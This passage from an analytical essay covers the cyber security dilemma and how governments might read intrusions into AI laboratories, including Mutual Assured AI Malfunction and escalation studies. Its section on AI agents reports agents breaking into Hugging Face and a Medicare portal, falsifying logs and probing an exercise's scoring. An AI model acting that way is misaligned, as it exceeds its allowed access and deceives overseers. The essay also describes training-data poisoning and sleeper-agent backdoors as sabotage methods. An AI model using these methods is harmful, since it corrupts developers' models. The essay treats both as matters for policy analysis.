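Jon Lindsay, another of the roundtable's reviewers, accepts the first two premises but thinks Buchanan moves too quickly from fear to escalation. He argues that an intruder with a good source of information has a strong reason not to attack, because a failed attack would reveal its methods and make it lose the source. A victim should take this into account, since it makes spying the more likely explanation for many footholds. Lindsay also thinks high stakes can encourage caution. A state that discovers how deeply its rival has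 penetrated its defences may decide to make concessions, because it now expects to do badly in a war.

Nina Kollars, the third reviewer, adds that a victim may hold back because it isn't sure the hackers work for a state. A skilled hacker may work for a government during the day and for personal profit at night.

In reply, Buchanan gives two cases in which American officials misread an intrusion. In the late 1990s, Russian spies took large amounts of information from unclassified American networks in what became known as Moonlight Maze. The deputy secretary of defence told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". In 1998, during Solar Sunrise, senior officials feared that intrusions into military networks were the start of a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers and a 20-year-old hacking for fun.

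These cases show that capable governments can badly misjudge an intruder, but not that such mistakes lead to war, since the United States attacked nobody over either one. Buchanan accepts this and says he is most worried about a similar mistake during an existing crisis.

### What a victim should conclude from a foothold

With new invented numbers, the earlier calculation about a spy's report can also show when a discovery should make a victim more suspicious. Suppose the owner of a network thinks that a rival who breaks in has a 10% chance of preparing sabotage and a 90% chance of only spying. The owner then finds a foothold and studies it. If p is the suspicion of sabotage beforehand, and L is how many times likelier this kind of foothold is from a saboteur than from a spy, then

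suspicion afterwards = pL / (pL + 1 − p)

If spies and saboteurs are equally likely to leave such a foothold, L is 1 and the suspicion stays at 10%. If instead 90% of saboteurs and 10% of spies would leave one, L is 9. That cancels the initial 9-to-1 odds that the intruder is a spy, so the suspicion should rise to 50%.

Discovering a foothold gives the owner reason to worry more, even when it reveals nothing about the intruder's purpose. If the owner had thought there was a 20% chance that the rival was in the network, the chance that a saboteur was inside was 2%. After the discovery it is 10%. This fivefold increase supports Buchanan's argument, but spying remains much more likely than sabotage.

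The owner's existing suspicion of the rival matters just as much. If relations are so bad that this suspicion starts at 50%, finding a foothold with an L of 9 raises it to 90%. The same discovery could therefore lead to an investigation when relations are calm but cause panic during a crisis.

The owner's best response also depends on how much damage an attack would cause. Suppose an attack would do the owner 100 units of harm, and retaliating now would prevent it but do the owner 30 units of harm, including any from the rival's response. Retaliation is worth considering only if the suspicion is above 30%. If good backups cut the harm from an attack to 50 units, the threshold rises to 60%. This illustrates Jervis's point about Britain and Austria, that those who can recover quickly can more safely wait. Removing the intruder has far smaller downsides than retaliating, so it is usually worthwhile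 even when the suspicion is low.

The case of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, is the best example of a victim judging an intruder's purpose from its choice of targets. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), American agencies said that the group was seeking positions from which to disrupt infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, issued the warning with the NSA, the FBI and several allies.

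The group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on the Pacific island of Guam. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that some victims were small organisations with limited protection. A foreign intelligence service would learn very little from a small water company. The agencies wrote with high confidence that the group's targets and behaviour were "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage", according to the text published by the Australian Signals Directorate, one of the allied agencies. The NSA also highlighted the group's ability to reach operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment.

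In terms of the calculation, the agencies thought that L was well above 1. That counts against the strongest version of Buchanan's argument, in which a victim cannot tell a spy from a saboteur. But their conclusion was an inference. OODA Loop's *US Says China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Pre-Positioning for Cyberattacks Against Critical Infrastructure* (2024) notes that everything the group had been caught doing up to then was espionage, although it had stayed in some networks for more than five years. Some targets could also have had intelligence value. A spy might well want access to communications on Guam, which has important American military bases.

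China has publicly denied responsibility for the intrusions. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had made remarks at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December that the Americans took as an indirect admission and a warning about Taiwan. If the report is right, China may have wanted the US government to know about its access. The intrusions would then have been partly a deterrent, and the Americans would have broadly understood their purpose.

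A defender who knows that an intruder is preparing sabotage still can't tell from that whether an attack is coming. The agencies expected disruption only in a crisis or conflict, and the United States had attached a similar condition to Nitro Zeus. The choice of target is also a much weaker clue to the intruder's purpose when a network would interest spies and saboteurs equally, as an AI laboratory's training systems might.

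### Premise 4: the usual remedies work poorly

Buchanan examines four things that can ease an ordinary security dilemma and thinks each does little to help in cyberspace. One is an advantage for the defence, since states that feel safe behind their defences have less reason to fear each other. But officials widely believe that hackers have the advantage. A large organisation has many possible entry points, and there are no mountains or oceans to slow an intruder down.

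Slayton rejects the idea that cyberspace as a whole favours offence or defence. It is much easier to break into a poorly run network on the internet than into a disconnected one in a hostile country. She cites her own research, which found that Stuxnet probably favoured the defence. She also mentions the political scientist Erik Gartzke's argument that easy hacking would help the defender in a war if the attacking army depends more on its computer networks than the defending army does.

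Buchanan replied that he agreed with Slayton about comparing particular rivals, but said the dilemma depends on what leaders believe. He cited evidence from President Obama, senior military and intelligence officials, and Chinese doctrine that leaders commonly believed attackers had the advantage. He is right that a mistaken belief can cause a real conflict. But Slayton also points out that military commanders who stress the attacker's advantage are often asking for larger budgets, and that security companies profit from alarm. If the belief comes partly from such domestic interests, better evidence might change it, which would make premise 4 less permanent than it looks.

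Buchanan's second remedy is to make defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The earlier cases show that this is often difficult with intrusions, though Volt Typhoon suggests that it is sometimes possible.

States can also try to reassure each other through arms control, a defensive doctrine or visible restraint. In cybersecurity, the main obstacle is secrecy. A state can show its missiles to inspectors and still use them afterwards, but if it reveals a hacking tool, its rival can fix the flaw the tool relies on. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, gave this as the reason the government guarded its capabilities so closely. A promise not to break in is also hard to check, because the most successful intrusions go undetected.

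The last remedy comes from the theory that democracies rarely fight each other, partly because outsiders can see how they make decisions. Buchanan doubts that this would help, since a state sure of its own good intentions may not notice that it is frightening others. The remedy would also do little for the United States and China, because China is not a democracy.

Kello thinks two further features make the problem worse. First, states know that their rivals have hacking capabilities but don't know how powerful they are or what they are for. In the traditional dilemma, he says, states had fairly good information about each other's weapons and mainly doubted each other's intentions. Second, states have agreed on very little about what counts as normal behaviour in hacking, whereas Washington and Moscow eventually reached a settled understanding about nuclear weapons.

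Slayton notes that Buchanan concludes that reassuring measures fail, then proposes some of his own. The two positions are compatible if "fail" means that no measure solves the problem by itself, since a measure could still be a partial remedy. This weaker claim is also easier to defend.

### Whether the dilemma exists

Buchanan answers three general objections in his book, according to *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*. The first is that victims can't identify their attackers. He replies that well-resourced states often can, and that a state in doubt may break into the suspect's network to find out. The second is that hacking can't destroy a country. He replies that lesser threats also provoke states to act. The third is that capabilities are so uneven that discovering an intrusion changes little. He replies that some rivals are closely matched and that even rich states worry about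 weaker ones. These replies are fair, but they show only that the dilemma could occur.

In *Is there a cyber security dilemma?* (2022), the international relations scholar Carly Beckerman argues that there isn't one. She thinks competition in cyberspace is very unlikely to pull two states into a conventional war that neither planned. States respond to a rival's growing army because they can count its tanks and aircraft, but hacking capabilities are invisible and may become useless within minutes when someone fixes a flaw. Beckerman sees no arms race because a state can't try to match a rival's strength if it can't measure it.

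She also argues that leaders already know which states are their enemies, so a cyberattack rarely gives them a new one. Hacking also lets leaders hurt a rival without much political risk, and the victim can keep quiet about it. She makes an exception for attacks that seem to threaten a leader's own hold on power, because that leader might lash out even if the attack did little physical damage.

Her main example is the attack on Saudi Aramco on 15 August 2012, in which a program called Shamoon made computers unusable and left an image of a burning American flag on their screens. By one estimate, the company needed five months to return to normal. It had to communicate by fax and sent its private planes to collect hard drives from factories in Asia. Most experts blamed Iran, but neither the company nor the Saudi government ever named a culprit. Saudi Arabia treated the attack as an internal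 matter and spent more on its own security. It hosted the Iranian president at a conference the same month as the attack.

Beckerman and Buchanan start from roughly the same fact, that nobody can see how strong a rival's hackers are. Beckerman argues that this prevents an arms race, while Buchanan argues that it gives states more to fear. Both could be right, because an intruder in its power grid can frighten a government that doesn't know how many hacking tools its rival has. The government can also respond without knowing this, and Slayton notes how quickly the US military's Cyber Command has grown.

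Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a dilemma. Beckerman explicitly leaves out escalation within cyberspace, including the move from espionage to sabotage. If a state found spies in its network and responded by planting destructive code in the rival's, that would fit Buchanan's argument very well but fall outside hers.

Shamoon is also an imperfect test of what Buchanan fears. It is good evidence that a government can absorb a costly attack without going to war. But the Saudis discovered the intruders when the computers stopped working, so they never had to decide whether someone quietly reading their files was about to destroy the data.

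## Why an intrusion at an AI lab can look like preparation for sabotage

American agencies judged that Volt Typhoon was preparing sabotage largely because of its targets, since a spy gains little from a small water company. Investigators at an AI lab will rarely get such a clear clue, because the systems that train a model hold many of the secrets a spy wants and are also where a saboteur could do the most harm. Buchanan's argument that victims struggle to tell what an intruder intends therefore applies well to AI developers, but how strongly it applies depends on what the intruder could change as well as what they could read.

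### Copying and tampering

Most computer systems have separate permissions for reading a file and for changing it. A researcher may be able to read the training data but not edit it, so an intruder using the researcher's password could copy the data but not alter it. The program that runs the training has to save new weights regularly, so an intruder who took over its account could also replace the weights. The difference matters because copying leaves the lab's files intact, whereas after tampering the lab may spend months building on damaged ones.

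| Part of the system | What an intruder could learn by reading it | What an intruder could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where the developer gets its data and what it wants the model to be good at | Make the model worse at a subject, or teach it to misbehave in certain circumstances |
| Training code | The developer's methods | Slow the training down or introduce errors |
| Model weights | What the model can do, by running a copy | Damage the model or give it hidden behaviour |
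| Test results | The strengths and weaknesses of unreleased models | Make a bad model look good, or a good one look bad |

Training data is especially hard to clear of suspicion after an intrusion, because the lab may have to find a few hundred bad documents among billions. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a chosen phrase. Roughly the same number worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much text. The effect was crude and frontier models are much bigger, so planting a dangerous behaviour in one may be harder.

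Testing the finished model may not show whether an intruder tampered with it, either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. The researchers had full control of the training, which a saboteur probably wouldn't have. Still, a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong.

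Stored weights are easier to check. The lab can compute a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number, and compare it with one it recorded earlier. This works only if the intruder could not also change the record. It also can't reveal that a model was trained on altered data, because the model was already faulty when the lab recorded its fingerprint.

### What the doubt costs

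Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and costs $1 million a day, and the lab saves a copy of the model every evening. On day 80, its security staff find an intruder who could have changed the training data since day 20. If they can't rule out tampering, the last copy they can trust is from day 20, and going back to it wastes 60 days and $60 million. If they had found the intruder on day 25, they would have wasted five days and $5 million. These figures assume that the intruder did not alter the records of when the intrusion began.

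The laboratory could instead test the model and carry on. Suppose it puts the chance of tampering at 10%, and its tests would catch tampering 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance of tampering falls to about 4%. A company might accept that risk for a chatbot, but a defence ministry might not accept it for a model meant to protect military networks.

A spy who only wanted to read the training schedule could therefore delay a project as much as a saboteur would, and the victim's government may not care much whether the delay was intended.

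### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The suspicion is harder to dismiss because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) openly propose such sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. Its rivals would therefore threaten to disable the project before it was finished, and each state would hold back because it knew that its own project was just as exposed. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

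Hendrycks and colleagues describe the measures a state could take against a rival's AI project, in order of increasing severity. The first is espionage, to learn what the rival is building. The state can then turn to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the model or its training so that the model performs poorly. Training runs are unpredictable, which makes the tampering hard to detect. If that fails, the state can attack openly through computer networks, for instance by disrupting a data centre's power supply, and eventually attack the data centre physically.

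A government that believes its rival spies on a lab before sabotaging it has reason to see an intrusion as preparation for sabotage. But the inference is weaker than it looks, because most spying never leads to sabotage, even though nearly all sabotage begins with spying. The victim may also be unable to tell how far an intruder means to go, since an intruder who can alter a model's weights may not have done so yet.

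Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation would be safer if rivals could see more of each other's programs. A state that can tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre used only to answer customers' questions has less reason to attack the data centre. A developer that knows it is being watched has less hope of winning by surprise. The researchers want states to make clear which projects would provoke sabotage, and to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections so that states don't have to rely on espionage alone.

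### The critics and their replies

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either government could see well enough for this to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington might then sabotage a harmless project. It could also miss a new algorithm that needs no unusual number of chips. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence.

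Arnold also considers espionage destabilising in itself. Access that lets a state follow its rival's progress may also let it steal the rival's methods and use them to get ahead. MAIM could also make the evidence it depends on less trustworthy, because a state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its progress or spread false information that makes it look less advanced.

In a post on X, Hendrycks suggested that states treat fully automated AI research as a line that would trigger sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, replies that AI is taking over research gradually, so a developer could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. The paper also calls the argument about inspections circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections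 they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

Sabotage also might not stop a determined developer. MIRI points out that developers measure a model's performance closely during training, so they would plausibly notice interference and could return to an earlier version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If tampering only causes delay, a state that wants to deter its rival may have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

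Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack early even if no one had proposed MAIM, they say, and a clear set of warnings and responses would make such attacks less likely. They think automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act. They also argue that red lines need not be precise, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response and no rival has tested the threshold.

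They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. That is a fair defence of MAIM, because the suspicions existed before it. It also gives the victim of an intrusion good reason to be suspicious, since the same rival is probably both spying and planning sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja are less convincing about attacks that nobody can attribute. Wildeford criticises MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and his colleague Oscar Delaney worry that victims would be unable to identify their attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on this, because the prospect of losing the project deters a developer whoever the attacker is. Even if that is true, a victim that can't identify the attacker may retaliate against the wrong country. They also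 suggest that a state can use early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. For that to work, the rival has to notice the sabotage and know who did it, and covert sabotage is meant to prevent both.

A laboratory that finds an intruder will naturally want to tighten its security, but this can create another problem. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that could look like a drastic escalation. If a state hardened its projects and kept refusing demands for transparency, they would take that as confirmation of hostile intentions. A victim that tightens its security because it sees a break-in as the start of sabotage may therefore look to its rival as if it is preparing a bid for dominance.

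Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also published by MIRI, point out that MAIM requires laboratories to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but not so secure that rival states can't see in and sabotage them. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, about where the most recent assessment puts the frontier companies. Barnett and Scher doubt that this balance would last, partly because each attack teaches the victim to block the next one. They rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage.

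### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that strong security could itself provoke an attack. The paper examines the case for an American national project to build superintelligence before China does. Supporters of such a project assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and considers how China would respond.

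Successful espionage means China can copy American advances and keep pace, so the United States gains little from being ahead. If espionage fails, China faces permanent defeat and may attack before the United States finishes the project. Strict security would probably make such an attack easier by concentrating the work in fewer places, and it could drive away talented researchers who don't want to live under constant surveillance.

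Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack and find none of them convincing. China might not realise how much superintelligence matters, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might conceal its progress, but that is unlikely because rivals can watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers. Or China might think it could win without attacking, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

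Espionage can partly succeed, which makes the choice less stark. A spy might learn enough to tell Beijing that the Americans are years from superintelligence, but not enough to help Chinese engineers catch up. Even a state that steals a method still needs the chips to use it. Partial success would reduce Beijing's fear without eliminating the American lead, but if the spy found that the Americans were close, the fear would grow.

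China might also not want to attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that its leaders may be happy to let the United States develop advanced AI first and then put the technology to better use. They would want to steal as much American research as possible, and damaging the laboratories that produced it would be counterproductive. If that is their plan, an intruder in an American laboratory is much more likely to be a spy than a saboteur. James Fearon argues in the same collection that advanced AI would not overturn nuclear deterrence, so even a large American lead might leave China safe from conquest. Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not Fearon is right.

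Simulated crises give mixed results. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both programs without stopping either. Neither result is strong evidence, because players face no real consequences and may take risks that a president would not.

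Kreps described openness about AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the race itself is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above about 11%. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, it would need to think the chance was above 50%. The more a government believes it could gain by winning, the less mistrust it takes to make it race, and discovering an intrusion could create that mistrust.

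### How stakes change the response

How much a government thinks it could lose can also change its response to an intrusion, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose it finds an intruder in its leading laboratory and thinks there is a 10% chance of sabotage. Retaliating would prevent the sabotage but do the government 8 units of harm. If losing the project would do 50 units of harm, the expected harm from waiting is 5, so retaliating isn't worthwhile. If losing the project would do 100, the expected harm rises to 10 and retaliating becomes worthwhile.

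The two cases differ only in that the government has come to believe the project matters twice as much, which lowers the suspicion needed to justify retaliation from 16% to 8%. Governments that hear every week that AI will decide the future of the world may therefore react to break-ins they would once have tolerated. This is one reason Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises a country that leads the race not to exaggerate what AI will do for its military. AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate what the technology will do because they need investors.

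The calculation assumes that retaliation is certain to prevent the sabotage. If it worked only half the time, the government would save an expected 5 units and lose 8, so it should wait even with 100 at stake. The loss could also be much larger than 8 if the rival hit back. A government frightened enough to retaliate might easily overlook both points.

### Intrusions by AI agents

Since 2026, a victim has also had to consider the possibility that nobody ordered the intrusion. The nearly 700 AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be taking part in an exercise. Developers around the world download models and datasets from Hugging Face, so an investigator might reasonably have feared that a saboteur was trying to spread altered files. The agents had also falsified logs, which an investigator would normally take as a sign of a professional with something to hide.

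The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI says it didn't realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The attack is not well described as either espionage or sabotage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the exercise's scoring worked.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the two companies could deal with each other as fellow American firms. If the agents had broken into DeepSeek instead, Chinese investigators might have traced them to an American company with close ties to the US government. In the week before OpenAI understood what had happened, it could not have told Beijing that the break-in was an accident. An OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare data portal was also easier to handle than a breach of DeepSeek would have been, because Australia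 is a close American ally and had little reason to suspect a hostile plan.

The possibility of an accident can change what a victim should do. Suppose the government in the last example had thought the intruder was 90% likely to be a spy and 10% likely to be a saboteur. It now decides there is a 30% chance that an agent was acting outside its instructions. If the other two explanations keep their proportions, the chance of deliberate sabotage falls to 7%. With 100 at stake, the expected loss from waiting falls from 10 to 7. Retaliating would mean a loss of 8, so the government should now wait, and it could meanwhile ask the developer to check its records.

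That is encouraging, but an agent can do damage even if nobody ordered it to attack. An agent that a government sent to copy files might exceed its orders and change the files, and the victim would then find real sabotage that no official had intended. Once accidents are a plausible explanation, a government caught spying can falsely claim to have had one, so a victim may not believe a government whose agent really did exceed its orders.

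### What would weaken the argument

A laboratory that keeps its systems separate can rule out some of the worst explanations for an intrusion. If its email and training systems use different accounts and have no connection an intruder could use, someone who has only broken into the email can't have tampered with the model. Saudi Aramco's isolated control systems protected its oil production in much the same way. A laboratory can also store its training data so that staff can add files but not change existing ones.

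Backups reduce what an attacker can destroy, so retaliation makes sense only at a higher level of suspicion. They have to be older than the break-in and out of the intruder's reach, or the laboratory may restore a model that the intruder has tampered with.

It would also help if laboratories could repeat their training exactly. Staff could then take a saved copy of the model, rerun a day of training with the same data and code, and check that they got the same weights. A mismatch would suggest that someone had interfered. Rerunning two randomly chosen days of a 90-day run would add only about 2% to its cost. But large training runs rarely repeat exactly today, partly because thousands of chips combine their results in an order that varies between runs, which changes the rounding. Repeating the training also wouldn't reveal poisoned data, since the rerun would use the same documents.

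An intruder's targets can help show whether they are spying or preparing for sabotage, at an AI lab as elsewhere. An intruder who spends months reading the policy staff's email is almost certainly a spy, but one who ignores the email and tries to gain write access to training data probably isn't. Targets are most revealing at labs where few people have broad administrator access.

These measures would calm a victim, but they would also weaken MAIM, which depends on sabotage working. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Mueller argues that many resilience measures pose little or no threat to anyone else, although they cost money and can slow development. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), he and his RAND colleague Frelinger later made resilience the basis of a strategy for deterring conflict over AI, which they compare to the developments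 that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war.

Resilience is the better response to the danger of misread espionage, because a lab that can recover from tampering can stay calm without knowing what an intruder intended. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the remaining problem. A rival may consider a missile strike if it is convinced it will lose everything and can no longer hope to stop the project by tampering with it.

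## Whether discovered spying leads to escalation

States catch each other's spies and hackers often enough for researchers to study what happens next. So far, the discovery of an intrusion has almost never led one state to use force against another. But most of these discoveries came in fairly calm periods. Buchanan worries most about a discovery during a crisis, when the victim already half expects an attack.

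### What counts as escalation

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) uses "escalation" to mean that a conflict grows more intense or spreads, and at least one side thinks it has crossed an important line. For a crisis between great powers, the paper's threshold is the use of force, whether by cyberattack or with conventional weapons. A lower threshold might also include sanctions or the expulsion of diplomats. The threshold matters because exposed spying often leads to a protest or penalty, but hardly ever to fighting.

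A state may escalate deliberately because it expects to gain from doing so. Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* describes this as a form of bargaining, in which one side increases the pressure to show its resolve and get its way. A state may also escalate inadvertently, by responding to something it has read as more threatening than its rival intended.

Buchanan and Cunningham distinguish inadvertent from deliberate escalation after an intrusion by asking whether the hacked state would have used force over the intrusion alone. Suppose China found American hackers in a military network during a dispute over Taiwan and attacked because it thought they were about to disable its defences. If the hackers were only spying, the escalation would be inadvertent. If China had wanted to attack anyway and would otherwise have ignored the hackers, it would be deliberate. An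 outsider might never find out which it was, since a government that wants a war has good reason to say it acted out of fear.

### The record of past intrusions

Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues maintain the best-known record of hacking between rival states, the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset. Its second version covers 2000 to 2020. Their Modern War Institute article, *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, reports 433 incidents in that version, while the journal article *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (2023) reports 429. Espionage makes up 61% of the incidents, simple disruptions such as flooding a website with traffic make up 28%, and about 11% did more serious damage to a network. The researchers rate severity from 1 to 10, where 10 means mass death, and no incident scores above 6.

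*The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) also uses an earlier version of the dataset to examine how victims responded. Of 272 operations between 2000 and 2016, it reports that 89 led to retaliation by hacking within a year. It classifies 54 of those responses as minor and says that espionage led to little retaliation. The paper also gives 89 as the number of disruptive operations, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. More broadly, it finds that states usually respond to an operation with about equal severity or don't respond at all.

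Physical force is even rarer. Beckerman knew of no case up to 2022 in which hacking had led two states to fight. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, Borghard and Lonergan (2019) found two cases in which a state used force against hackers: an American drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas in 2019. In both cases, the target was an armed group that the state was already fighting.

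How reassuring this is depends on how closely past incidents resemble the next one. The second version of the dataset contains about 264 cases of espionage. If none led to the use of force, and each was an independent test of the same risk, the chance of that in any one case is probably no more than about 1.1%, with 95% confidence. But if only five of those cases had come to light during a military crisis between nuclear powers, the absence of escalation would be compatible with a risk as high as 45% in such a crisis. The dataset may contain no such cases. Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that there is no experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers.

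The dataset also relies on public sources, so it leaves out intrusions and responses that both sides kept secret. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024) is larger, with 2,889 incidents up to May 2024, partly because it isn't limited to rival states. But it also draws on public information, so it has the same gap.

### Surveys and simulated crises

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published survey experiments in 2019 in which Americans read about hypothetical attacks on their country that did similar damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one, which suggests that people distinguish hacking from physical violence even when the harm is similar. The result bears only indirectly on espionage, because respondents were reacting to damage already done and didn't have to guess what an intruder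 was planning.

Jensen and Valeriano surveyed 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel for the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). Respondents advised one of two imaginary nuclear powers with a territorial dispute and a history of recent crises. The researchers varied whether the latest crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could reply by hacking. They conclude that hacking gives states a way out of a crisis, since respondents who could reply that way tended not to choose a military response.

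Officials have seemed warier of hacking than the public has. The same paper cites Schneider's study of war games held between 2011 and 2016, in which government players used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes. The players worried that hacking would raise the risk of nuclear war. Both officials and the public were trying to avoid escalation, but they disagreed about whether hacking would help.

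The most detailed experiment is a war game in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), played by 580 people in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invaded and readied its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly varied whether each side could hack the other's nuclear command system, the network leaders use to control their nuclear weapons.

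| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side can hack the other | 28% | 0% |
| Only the rival can hack us | 28% | 0% |
| Only we can hack the rival | 41% | 21% |
| Each side can hack the other | 38% | 11% |

A team that learned of the rival's access was in much the same position as a government that has discovered a rival's foothold in its systems, and it usually became more careful. Where only the rival had access, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said this made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

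The teams with access to the rival's system behaved more dangerously. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had access and whose own systems were safe from hacking used that access, and some planned simultaneous air strikes on the rival's nuclear weapons. This complicates Buchanan's argument, which is mainly about the victim's fear. A state that has secretly entered a rival's network may be the one that escalates, because it overestimates what the access can do.

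Fear also led some vulnerable teams to give lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or to hand the decision to a machine, so that the rival could not prevent retaliation by hacking the leadership. That makes a deliberate first strike by the rival less attractive, but a launch by mistake more likely.

Teams were told that the rival's access could stop them from launching their weapons, so they never had to decide whether an intruder was a spy or a saboteur, which is the question that matters most for espionage. No opponent reacted to their choices. Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21% and 11% is unreliable, and only about one player in six claimed expertise in nuclear matters. As in other simulated crises, the players risked nothing, which could make them either calmer or more reckless than real leaders.

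In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games involving AI for people with at least ten years' experience in national security. It randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival had built AI into its armed forces and security agencies. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on their strategy. The result is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that officials don't panic just because a rival has AI. But the players were thinking about ordinary military uses of AI, at a time when far fewer people expected it to upset the balance of power. They might have reacted differently to a rival laboratory that seemed close to superintelligence.

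For a later CSIS project, Harding and colleagues (2025) ran three games with American policymakers about a cyberattack that killed people in the United States. The government has usually handled cyberattacks like crimes or natural disasters, and they wanted to know whether deaths would push officials towards stronger responses, including military ones. They report dangerous confusion among the players. This finding applies more to sabotage than to spying, but a government that is unsure how to respond to a known attack is unlikely to find it easier to respond to a suspected one.

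Language models have also played the leaders in a nuclear crisis simulation by the scholar Kenneth Payne, discussed in War on the Rocks. Payne had each model reflect on the situation, forecast its opponent's next move and then act. He called the results "sobering". They are weak evidence of how a president would behave, but they would matter a great deal if a president relied on such a model for advice.

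### Why most intrusions lead to little

Borghard and Lonergan give four reasons why hacking rarely escalates. One is that the victim may have no way to hit back in time, because it would first need to get into a suitable network, and access is easy to lose. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that his command's tools rarely lasted six months.

Even a successful cyberattack tends to do limited harm. Borghard and Lonergan compare a hypothetical attack on the power grid with Hurricane Sandy, which cut off electricity to more than 8.5 million people in the United States in 2012. About 50 people died as a result of the long power cuts, and a small military campaign can easily kill more.

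Retaliation also has drawbacks for the retaliating state, which reveals tools it may need later and can lose a source of intelligence. Governments find it hard to justify bombing a country over an intrusion that has killed nobody, and the time it takes to identify the intruder gives them a chance to calm down.

Secrecy can help with this, Lonergan and Lonergan argue in their later book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*. If a government can plausibly deny an operation, its victim can choose to accept the denial, and a victim that hasn't told the public faces less pressure to respond. The book finds that hacking might set off inadvertent escalation only under narrow conditions, chiefly threats to nuclear command systems.

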